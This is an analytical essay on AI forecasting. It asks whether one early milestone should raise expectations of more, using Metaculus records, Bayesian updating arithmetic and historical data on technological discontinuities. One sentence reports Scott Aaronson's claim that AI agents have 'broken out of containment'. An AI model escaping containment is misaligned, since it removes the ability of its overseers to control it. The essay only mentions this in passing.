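# Does a Recent Surprise in AI Progress Justify Expecting More Surprises Soon?

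## The argument from one surprise to the next

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, such as beating a professional at a video game, writing working computer code or winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Since about 2016, researchers and forecasting websites have collected dated predictions for dozens of milestones, and many of these predictions can now be checked against what happened. Some milestones came years earlier than predicted, while others are overdue.

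When an AI milestone arrives earlier than expected, people often draw a narrow or a broad inference from it. The narrow inference is that we should expect faster progress in the same field or on closely related tasks. For example, if a program beats a StarCraft professional sooner than expected, stronger StarCraft programs may follow sooner too. The broad inference is that any milestone may be near, including AI that outperforms people at everything.

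### A tally from 2022

*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (AABoyles, 2022) made the broad inference unusually openly. It argued that if AI progress had generally surprised forecasters, people should expect transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) sooner than they did. AABoyles is a user of Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities and dates on future events and earn points for accuracy. The essay was a winning entry in a contest on AI progress that drew more than 20 entries (Metaculus, *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*). It started from a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI listing feats that had once been very hard for AI. AABoyles looked up what Metaculus users had predicted about those feats, added four areas where AI still had some way to go, and asked whether progress on each had surprised the forecasters.

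| Field | Surprise? | What lay behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | No | AlphaFold 2 was already close to the "breakthrough" score when Metaculus asked |
| Image generation | Somewhat | No direct forecast; the predicted date for a loosely related event kept moving closer |
| StarCraft | Yes | The win came about six months before the predicted date |
| Poker, three or more players | No | Forecasters were near 50%; the deadline passed and the win came two years later |
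| Winograd schemas (pronoun puzzles that need common sense) | No | The competitions behind the questions never took place |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (an Atari game) | Unknown, probably not | An earlier predicted date had passed two and a half years before |
| Physical tasks | Unknown | Lego assembly and robot soccer were still open |
| Academic tests | Unknown | Still open |
| Programming | Yes | AI wrote code sooner than predicted |

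Two clear cases and one partial case out of nine are weak evidence for a general claim, and AABoyles warned against using the table to estimate how often surprises happen. Nobody had set a threshold for "surprise" in advance, and several of the Metaculus questions matched the feats poorly. AABoyles thought it more important that surprises had happened at all, and argued that if narrow systems could surprise forecasters, "it isn't a huge inductive leap" to think general AI could too.

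The essay also contains the main objection to its own argument. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and a calibrated forecaster is surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. Progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* was slow. Forecasters had expected AI to master the game well before 2022, but it is hard to learn by trial and error because a player must carry out a long, exact series of moves before scoring any points. AABoyles conceded that a contrarian could use the same table to argue that transformative AI will be late.

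Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised. Suppose a forecaster gives a range for each of 50 milestones, with a 10% chance that the milestone comes before the range and a 10% chance that it comes after. If the forecaster is calibrated, about five milestones will come too early and about five too late, so a few early ones are consistent with good forecasting. Brundage's list also consisted of feats on which AI had recently done well, so it was unlikely to include milestones that came late.

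The StarCraft result, the clearest "yes" in the table, seems a milder surprise when the forecasts are examined closely. The game was among the subjects of Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017), a series of forecasting questions. Before the decisive competition began, users expected an "impressive defeat" of a professional in 18 months. When the result came out on 24 January 2019, they still expected it to be about six months away. But their final forecast was wide, with a median of 8 August 2019 and a middle half running from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The result came five days before this range, so forecasters had given such an early date a chance of less than one in four, though the quartiles alone aren't enough to work out how much less.

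Secrecy also accounted for part of the gap. AlphaStar, DeepMind's winning program, played the decisive matches on 19 December, according to the company's announcement (DeepMind, 2019). The timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* shows that it had beaten another professional a week earlier. DeepMind kept both results to itself, so for about six weeks Metaculus users were predicting the date of something that had already happened.

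No early second surprise followed in StarCraft. In November 2019, Metaculus user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) asked, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* The question closed four years later with the milestone still unmet. This is weak evidence about how hard the task is, because the people best placed to reach the milestone may have stopped trying. Scientific American reported that the final AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player, yet DeepMind regarded the StarCraft challenge as complete.

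### What counts as a surprise

Here, a surprise is an outcome to which a forecast recorded in advance gave low probability, whether it came earlier or later than expected. The definition needs an earlier forecast because surprise requires a comparison between what someone expected and what happened. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013), an article on the psychology of the two, uses this requirement to distinguish surprise from novelty. A person who has never wondered whether a computer could write a school essay may be astonished by the first one, even though no prediction has failed.

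Public astonishment is therefore a poor substitute for a recorded forecast. The press called ChatGPT "shocking" and "breathtaking" when it appeared in late 2022, but Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that it hardly moved a long-running Metaculus forecast for general AI. That forecast had fallen steeply around April 2022, when Google published a paper, little noticed outside the field, on a language model called PaLM.

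Experiments on individuals also support this. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and to say how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. On average, participants put the chance at 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. When they guessed wrong, participants were more surprised if they had been more confident. An overconfident public will therefore be surprised by events that a careful forecaster had allowed for. In a second experiment, participants became less confident after a wrong answer, but their reported surprise had no further effect on their confidence in the next round.

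Hindsight bias, the tendency to recall an outcome as more predictable than it was, makes past surprises seem smaller. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who insist, once AI has done something dramatic, that no one ever denied it could, when they themselves had denied it. Aaronson also makes a current version of the broad inference. He argues that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment or solved famous mathematical problems, and that these things have now happened. But this argument also depends on Aaronson's recollection of what colleagues would have said. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, recommends writing predictions down, because people forget both what they thought impossible a few years ago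 and what they thought would be trivial by now and is not.

Some forecasters have defined surprise as a change in the forecast. The Metaculus question *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* counts a tripling of the odds within two months as a surprise, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A rise from 10% to 25% qualifies, since the odds go from 1 in 9 to 1 in 3. This is easy to measure, but forecasters sometimes revise because a striking event has made them think about the question, and they might have reached the same view without it. A change in the forecast of the same event between two dates is better called a forecast revision and treated separately from whether the earlier forecast failed.

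### Whose forecast

An event that surprises one group may not surprise another, so it matters who made the forecast. Three groups supply most of the record.

Surveyed researchers know the technology firsthand, but few of them forecast regularly, and their answers depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

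Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most are generalists with no special knowledge of AI. They earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or so, and the habits that score well on those questions may not work on longer-term ones. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always answers "about 0%" will score better than one who answers 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes decades on average.

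Open forecasting sites such as Metaculus take predictions from anyone and combine them. They react to news faster than a yearly survey can, and Sarma and colleagues credit them with good calibration on short, well-specified questions. But participants are self-selected and may share a bias towards technology. The sites also need criteria that someone can check, so their questions about "general AI" tend to describe something easier than the survey questions do.

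### Three conclusions that people run together

When a milestone arrives earlier than forecast, someone may conclude that published forecasts in this field underestimate the speed of progress, that progress has sped up, or that any milestone may be near. People treat these claims as interchangeable, but each needs different evidence.

Showing that forecasts are too slow requires questions chosen without regard to how they turned out, and errors that are mostly in one direction. AABoyles hand-picked nine fields. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon 2021), published a year earlier, covers every AI question on the site. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied that about 17.5 would happen, and 11 did. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than predicted in eight cases and slower in eight. Only two of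 the 16 results fell within the middle 50% of the forecast range, where well-calibrated forecasts would have put about eight, so the forecasters were far too confident but not consistently too slow or too fast.

By contrast, six of the seven resolved questions about when something would happen had resolved early. Dillon recognized that this sample was skewed toward early arrivals, because questions about late milestones stay open. When Dillon included the open questions, forecasters had thought five milestones were at least 75% likely to have happened by then, but only two had. Dillon called all this weak evidence that forecasters expected too much, partly because AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together.

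Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress in 69 resolved questions from a later set. But forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" therefore fits benchmark scores much better than it fits the rest of the record up to 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar comparison for newer forecasts.

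Showing that progress has sped up requires measuring its rate before and after, and a surprise is not such a measurement. If a test score rises by ten points every year while forecasters keep expecting five, a steady trend will surprise them every year. A surprise may also occur because the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Yudkowsky thinks the win mainly showed that a machine could play superb chess without general techniques, and that people learned little from it about progress towards general AI. This problem will recur, because the impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

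A prediction of further surprises is better supported when it names a cause. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post by the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, predicts another surprise in a section headed "Another surprise ahead?", mainly because forecasters seemed to be underestimating spending. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. If forecasters have an input that badly wrong, whatever depends on it will surprise them again. This supports a narrow inference about language models and gives no reason to expect surprises from, for example, robots that assemble Lego.

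The third conclusion, that any milestone may be near, requires evidence that a surprise in one field makes early arrivals in others more likely. To test this, one would list milestones in several fields beforehand, wait for a surprise in one field, and see whether milestones in the others then arrived early more often than usual. AABoyles's table is not such a test, but it shows that a surprise in programming can occur alongside a long delay in an Atari game.

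### Possible soon and probable soon

"Any milestone may be near" could mean that nobody can responsibly rule out its arriving soon, even if the chance is only 3%, or that it will probably arrive soon, which requires a chance above half. Most of the classic examples support only the first reading. Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew, and that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concludes that an event feels "decades away" to an expert whether the true wait is fifty years or two. This undermines confident denials, but it gives no reason to think that the wait is two years, and Yudkowsky grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.

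Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. The exchange shows that the panelists were willing to rule out little, but they may still have thought the other feats unlikely.

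The two readings also differ when there are many milestones. If ten independent milestones each have a 5% chance of arriving this year, the chance that at least one arrives is about 40%. It can therefore be reasonable to expect another surprise somewhere, even though anyone who expects a particular milestone to arrive is probably wrong.

A small chance can still justify preparation. AABoyles concludes that if nobody knows when transformative AI will come, the best time to prepare is probably now. This argument about what to do under uncertainty would hold even if forecasters had never been surprised, but it doesn't raise the probability that transformative AI will come soon. Alexander warns against treating uncertainty as evidence about timing in either direction. People hear "we don't know that it's late" and conclude that it must be soon, or hear "we don't know that it's soon" and conclude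 that it must be late. We need the rules of probability to work out whether one surprise should raise a 5% chance to 6% or to 50%.

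## How far one surprise should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 5% chance of arriving within three years, and then a different milestone arrives much earlier than expected. How far the 5% should rise depends mostly on the forecaster's earlier beliefs, including how likely they thought such a surprise was and how closely connected they thought the two milestones were. Probability theory restricts which combinations of these beliefs are consistent, but it cannot supply the beliefs themselves.

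### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

Let p be the present probability of a milestone, and let q be the chance that some piece of news arrives by next year. Write p₁ for the probability the forecaster would give after the news, and p₀ for the probability if the news doesn't come. Then

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

This is the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities. The milestone happens either with the news or without it, and the two terms are the chances of those two cases. The right-hand side is also the average of the two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, so a coherent forecaster's expected next forecast equals the present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

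The rule can also be stated in terms of betting. If a forecaster's probability were going to rise on average, someone who knew this could buy a bet from the forecaster at today's price and expect to sell it back at a profit. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025), a statistics paper, uses betting to model the testing of forecasts that change over time.

Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today has to be 42%. If they say 10% today, they are expecting to be alarmed later by something they already think will happen. Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake. An earlier Carlsmith report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the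 relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if the AI is built, and Carlsmith expected to be more worried than that when actually faced with it.

The rule also limits how likely a large jump can be. If a forecast of p has a chance q of being multiplied by x, those cases alone contribute q × x × p to the average, which must equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. Someone whose forecast is 5% can give at most a 10% chance to raising it to 50% next year. If someone thinks a major AI surprise has a 22% chance of happening each year, and would respond to one by giving some other milestone a 50% chance of arriving soon, their current forecast for that milestone must be at least 11% (22% × 50%), even if a quiet year would lower it to zero. They can't consistently say 5% before the surprise and 50% after it.

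Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a limit on how much a forecast should be expected to move in total. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p) and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. If a forecaster revises by the rules of probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 5% has an uncertainty of 0.0475 and should expect no more movement than that over the whole life of the question. A single jump from 5% to 50% is a movement of 0.2025, more than four times as much.

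A forecast's average expected change has to be zero, but the direction can still be predictable, so a forecast that falls month after month may be sound. Lewis (2023) explains this in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, using events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving this year, and each day it hasn't arrived, it has the same chance of arriving the next day. If six months pass without it, the chance for the remaining six is about 11%. The forecast therefore has an 89% chance of falling to 11% by midyear and an 11% chance of jumping to 100%, which averages to 20%.

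Under this rule, a forecaster who moves the median date for a milestone from 2040 to 2035, but still thinks it will probably come before 2035, hasn't finished revising. After a full revision, the forecaster should think the milestone is equally likely to come before or after the new median date, and can't expect further surprises in a known direction.

### Other people's forecasts

A person can sometimes expect other people's forecasts to keep moving. If the news justifies a change from 2040 to 2030 and a forecasting site has only reached 2036, someone who has understood the news can expect the site's date to keep getting earlier. This is called underreaction, where forecasters revise too little in response to news and their later revisions tend to go in the same direction. When forecasters overreact, they revise too far, and later revisions tend to go back.

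Yudkowsky has complained about watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis replies that seeing the crowd move towards your view is poor evidence that you are a better forecaster. Suppose a calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, an overconfident person gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. The crowd ends up moving towards the overconfident person in those nine cases. But the one miss adds so much error that this person's Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, is 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180.

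Economists have better tests, which use long records of forecasts. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested whether successive revisions to a forecast are correlated. A forecaster might raise a forecast of next year's economic growth from 2.0% in January to 2.3% in February and 2.5% in March. Over many such sequences, an upward revision should be no more likely than usual to follow another, because a forecaster who knew of the pattern would have made both changes at once. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. The pattern was consistent with forecasters disliking large, sudden changes that would make them look inconsistent.

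Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with the errors that followed. Their test fits this equation to a series of forecasts:

outcome − current forecast = α + β × (current forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If forecasters use all the news, the revision doesn't help to predict the error and β is zero. If β is positive, forecasters who raise their forecast are still too low on average, which is underreaction. If β is negative, they have raised it too much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation. So when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation was typically another 1.2 points above the revised forecast.

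The same test works with dates. If a site moves its forecast for a milestone from 2040 to 2036 and the milestone then arrives in 2030, the revision is minus four years and the error is minus six. The matching signs suggest underreaction. But one case is weak evidence, and a dozen milestones reached in the same wave of progress aren't independent. The test also leaves out milestones that haven't arrived, which skews it towards early arrivals, as in Dillon's sample.

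The average forecast can underreact to news even when individual forecasters overreact. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied the test to 22 series of professional forecasts of variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates. β was positive (underreaction) in 17 of the 22 series for the average forecast, but negative (overreaction) in 14 for individual forecasters. Their explanation is that people see different pieces of news. Suppose some AI news justifies bringing a date forward by four years, but only half the forecasters notice it, and they bring theirs forward by six. Each of them has overreacted by 50%, which is about the size of the effect that Bordalo and colleagues estimated, yet the average has moved by only three years, one less than the news justifies.

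Members of an open forecasting site may also be slow to revise their forecasts. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* applies Nordhaus's idea to daily changes in the site's forecasts. Its author describes being slow to revise forecasts on unfamiliar subjects until a question gets enough interest to reach the front page, and then usually moving towards the crowd. A site's median could therefore drift for weeks after a surprise, as people return to forecasts they had left alone.

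Individuals overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence. Augenblick and Rabin tested more than three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. By this account, a flashy demonstration could move AI forecasts too far, while a solid but dull measurement moves them too little. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers almost 500 questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the less skilled tended to make rare, large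 ones or repeat their earlier forecasts.

After a surprise, the average forecast may therefore keep moving in the same direction until forecasters have fully absorbed the news. Someone who thinks the evidence justifies a forecast of 2030 for a milestone can expect a crowd whose average is 2036 to move towards 2030, but this is no reason to expect the milestone itself before 2030. Checking whether AI forecasts have behaved this way requires the record of their revisions since ChatGPT's release.

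### A fast world and a slow world

To decide how far to update on a surprise, a forecaster has to compare explanations for it. Suppose the two explanations are a fast world, where each year has a 50% chance of a major AI surprise, and a slow world, where the chance is 10%. If the forecaster starts out 30% confident that the world is fast, the chance of a surprise in the coming year is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%.

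Then a surprise happens. A surprise is five times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, so the odds in favour of the fast world rise from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of 68%. The chance of another surprise next year is now 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.1, or 37%.

| What has happened | Probability of the fast world | Chance of a surprise next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 22% |
| A quiet year | 19% | 18% |
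| A surprise | 68% | 37% |
| A surprise, then a quiet year | 54% | 32% |
| Two surprises in two years | 91% | 47% |

The forecaster has good reason to raise the estimate from 22% to 37%, but should still expect next year to pass without a surprise. If it does, the estimate falls to 32%. The figures also satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, the estimate has a 22% chance of rising to 37% and a 78% chance of falling to 18%, and the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 22%.

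How far the forecast moves depends mostly on how much the chance of a surprise differs between the two worlds. If the slow world had a 30% yearly chance of a surprise, the same event would raise the forecast only from 36% to 38%, because it would have been fairly likely in either world.

In *Against learning from dramatic events* (2024), Alexander uses this arithmetic to ask how much it matters whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Someone who thinks the chance of a lab-leak pandemic per decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10% starts with an estimate of about 21%. Proof that COVID was a lab leak would raise the estimate to 27.5%, and proof that it wasn't would lower it to about 20%. Alexander argues that a person who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too. Similarly, if a 37% chance of another AI surprise justifies some precaution, a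 22% chance may well have justified it already.

### What the forecaster already knew

A forecaster with a long record to draw on should react less than one with a short record. A standard model of this treats surprises as random events that arrive at a steady average rate, known as a Poisson process. The forecaster doesn't know the rate and describes the uncertainty about it with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The expected number of surprises per year is a/b. After n surprises in t years, it becomes

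(a + n) / (b + t)

The forecaster thus reasons like someone who had already seen a surprises in b years and then adds the new ones to the count.

Two forecasters who both expect 0.20 surprises a year can respond differently to the same surprise. The first has a = 1 and b = 5, like a person who has watched a field for five years and seen one surprise. A surprise in the next year raises this forecaster's expected rate by two-thirds, to 2/6, or 0.33. The second has a = 10 and b = 50, and the same surprise raises the expected rate only to 11/51, or 0.22. In both cases, four more quiet years would bring the rate back to exactly 0.20, because both had expected one surprise in five years.

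People can reasonably disagree about which of these forecasters to imitate. Someone who regards modern AI as a new kind of technology will choose a small b, because only a few years of experience are relevant. Treating AI as one technology among many allows a and b to be set from historical counts of technology jumps, which makes b large. The model also assumes a steady rate. If AI progress has sped up, the quiet years of the past are a poor guide to the present. A forecaster should then give them less weight, which means a smaller b and a stronger reaction to each new surprise.

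It is a mistake, though, for a forecaster with fifty years of relevant evidence to react to a surprise as if they had only five. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people who give too little weight to their prior beliefs. Such people can overreact to new information, and over time their beliefs follow what they learned most recently.

### From one milestone to another

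So far the forecaster has counted surprises of any kind. The broad inference is about particular milestones, and how far one surprise should move those forecasts depends on how closely the milestones' arrival dates are connected.

Suppose a forecaster's median waiting time for a milestone is 15 years, and the natural logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. One standard deviation is then a factor of about 2.2, so the forecaster gives the milestone a roughly two-thirds chance of arriving in 7 to 33 years and a 2% chance of arriving within 3 years.

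Now a second milestone arrives two standard deviations early. If it has the same spread, it could be something that forecasters expected in a year and that took about ten weeks. Let r be the correlation between the two waiting times on the logarithmic scale. The news multiplies the median for the first milestone by e^(−1.6r) and shrinks its standard deviation to 0.8 × √(1 − r²). Ignoring the ten weeks that have gone by, the results are:

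| Correlation | New median for the first milestone | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years | 2% |
| 0.1 | 13 years | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7 years | 12% |
| 0.9 | 4 years | 31% |

At a correlation of 0.1, even a very early arrival of the second milestone barely changes the forecast for the first. At 0.5, it makes the first about six times as likely to arrive within three years, though the chance is still only one in eight. Late arrivals also matter. At a correlation of 0.5, a second milestone that came two standard deviations late would push the median for the first from 15 years away to 33.

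After a surprise on one task, it is usually safer to revise forecasts for closely related tasks than for AI progress as a whole, because closely related tasks should be more correlated. Two milestones may both depend on cheaper computing power or better general-purpose models, in which case the early arrival of one makes an early arrival of the other more likely. The correlation will be low if the first milestone was reached by a trick that works only on that task, or if the other has a separate obstacle, such as a shortage of training data.

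Direct measurements are scarce. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022) tested whether a language model's gain on a task predicts the next, larger model's gain on the same task. Published scores for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla on dozens of tasks showed correlations of about zero. For example, gains between PaLM's small and medium versions explained 4% of the variation in gains between its medium and large versions.

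Commenters objected that scores on single tasks are noisy. A lucky score for the medium model makes the first gain look bigger and the second look smaller, so noise alone should produce a negative correlation. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that some tasks kept improving faster than others, by just enough to cancel the noise. The method also compares tasks, so it can't detect an advance that improves all of them together, which is the kind of connection the broad inference depends on. The result does cast doubt on the assumption that a task whose score has just jumped will jump again with the next model.

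### When the model itself fails

These calculations assume that the forecaster's assumptions are right. In the two-world example, no run of surprises could push the estimate above 50%, because the forecaster never considered a world faster than that. Alexander generally opposes large revisions after a single event, but *Against learning from dramatic events* allows them when the event exposes a flaw in the forecaster's model or was so unlikely under that model that one occurrence is enough.

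Suppose the forecaster is 90% confident in a method that gave an early arrival only a 2% chance. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the method is poor and the true uncertainty is much wider, in which case the early arrival had a 20% chance. When the early arrival happens, the odds that the method is poor rise from 1:9 to 10:9. This one event lowers the forecaster's confidence in the method from 90% to about 47%.

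But a poor method can produce dates that are too early as well as too late. If the wider uncertainty raises the standard deviation for the milestone with a 15-year median from 0.8 to 1.2, the chance of arrival within 3 years rises from 2% to 9%, and so does the chance that it takes more than 75 years. A forecaster who weights the narrower and wider forecasts by confidence in each would raise both chances from about 3% before the surprise to about 6% after it, and the median would stay at 15 years.

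Doubt about the forecasting model therefore somewhat supports the claim that nobody can rule out an early arrival, but not the claim that one is likely. To move the median earlier, a forecaster would need separate evidence that forecasts generally underestimate the pace of progress.

### Early arrivals get noticed

A milestone that arrives early makes news that day, but people may stop asking about one that fails to arrive, since no particular day draws attention to it. Even on a forecasting site, overdue questions can go unresolved. After Dillon published *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, the person who had written many of the site's unresolved AI questions told Dillon they intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks. Eighteen months later, Dillon added a note that this had not happened.

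Forgetting the quiet periods can distort an estimate badly. If the forecaster with a = 1 and b = 5 then sees two surprises in ten years, the correct new rate is 3/15, or 0.20, the same as at the start. Forgetting the eight years without surprises would raise the estimate to 3/7, or 0.43.

How far a surprise should move a forecast also depends on how many milestones people are watching. Suppose there are 20, and each independently has a 5% chance of arriving surprisingly early this year if AI progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is fast. If a forecaster picks one milestone in advance and it comes early, that event was twice as likely under fast progress. But a forecaster who waits to see whether any of the 20 comes early will find at least one 64% of the time if progress is slow and 88% of the time if it is fast. Finding one is then only about 1.4 times as likely under fast progress, so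 it should move the forecast much less.

Counting all 20 is better. On average, there should be one early arrival a year in the slow world and two in the fast world. Even so, a year with exactly two early arrivals would favour the fast world by odds of only about 3 to 2, and telling the two worlds apart with any confidence would take several years of complete counts.

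## Repeated jumps in the history of technology

Older technologies offer a much longer record than AI of whether one sudden advance leads to another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The trends include the longest bridge span, the fastest Atlantic crossing and the rating of the best chess program. The group wanted to know how likely AI is to leap ahead of its earlier progress on the way to human-level ability, and one of its questions was whether a technology that has leapt ahead once is more likely to do so again.

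### Measuring jumps in years

The group measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts called a jump of more than ten years a discontinuity, and a large one if it reached 100 years. It also called a discontinuity "robust" if the new point clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, which the lead researcher, Katja Grace, judged subjectively. Even a jump of several hundred years could fail to count as robust if the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to show where the trend was heading.

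The group found 88 discontinuities. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Some events produced jumps in several trends. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set records for carrying both passengers and military payloads. The 88 discontinuities therefore came from 63 events, and the 14 large robust ones from only ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these ten events, and the group's data show what happened next in most cases.

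| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years | What came next on that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | Over 1,000 | Taller pyramids for about a century, then no record for almost 4,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | No larger ship for about 40 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Another large robust jump in 1866 |
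| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | No other jump found before 1929 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A 120-year jump in 1942, not robust |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 | Jumps of 19 and 25 years in 1938 and 1945, then the missile of 1957 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | A 45-year plateau from 1937 |
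| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | The data end here |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | No later jump listed |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | 40 degrees more in six years, then a long plateau |

### How often a second jump came

Of the trends with any discontinuity, 70% had at least one more. Of those with a large robust discontinuity, only 17% had a second. These figures are hard to interpret unless we know how often second jumps would occur by chance, which AI Impacts did not publish. The "by chance" columns below are a new calculation from the group's counts, using a Poisson model in which jumps fall at random and every trend has the same expected number.

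| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | By chance | Of those, trends with a second | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 53% | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Large | 39 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 43% |
| Robust | 20 | 42% | 41% | 25% | 24% |
| Large and robust | 14 | 32% | 31% | 17% | 17% |

For the large robust jumps, the expected number per trend is 14/38, or 0.37. Under the model, a trend then has a 31% chance of at least one jump and a 5% chance of two or more, so about 17% of the trends with one jump should have a second. The record matches these figures almost exactly, so it shows no sign that one clear, very large jump makes another more likely.

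The full set of 88 jumps looks different. If they had fallen at random, only about four trends would have had none, but 18 had none and the other 20 averaged 4.4 each. The lesser jumps are therefore concentrated in certain trends. The 70% figure alone does not show this, since chance would give 75%.

Most of the repeated jumps were in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities that people value in a product but that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Sixteen of the 38 trends measured product features, and they had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. A builder with enough money can decide to make something far bigger than the last one, and another builder can do it again later. Technical measures, such as the energy of particle accelerators, averaged only one discontinuity per trend.

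The close match for large robust jumps is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on only two repeats in 12 trends. Even if a first jump doubled the chance of a second, from 17% to 33%, the chance of seeing two or fewer repeats would be 18%. The trends also overlap. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 12, because the group measured structure height in several ways, and the *Great Eastern* accounts for two. Counting the pyramid and the ship once each leaves nine trends, and two repeats in nine trends is a rate of 22%.

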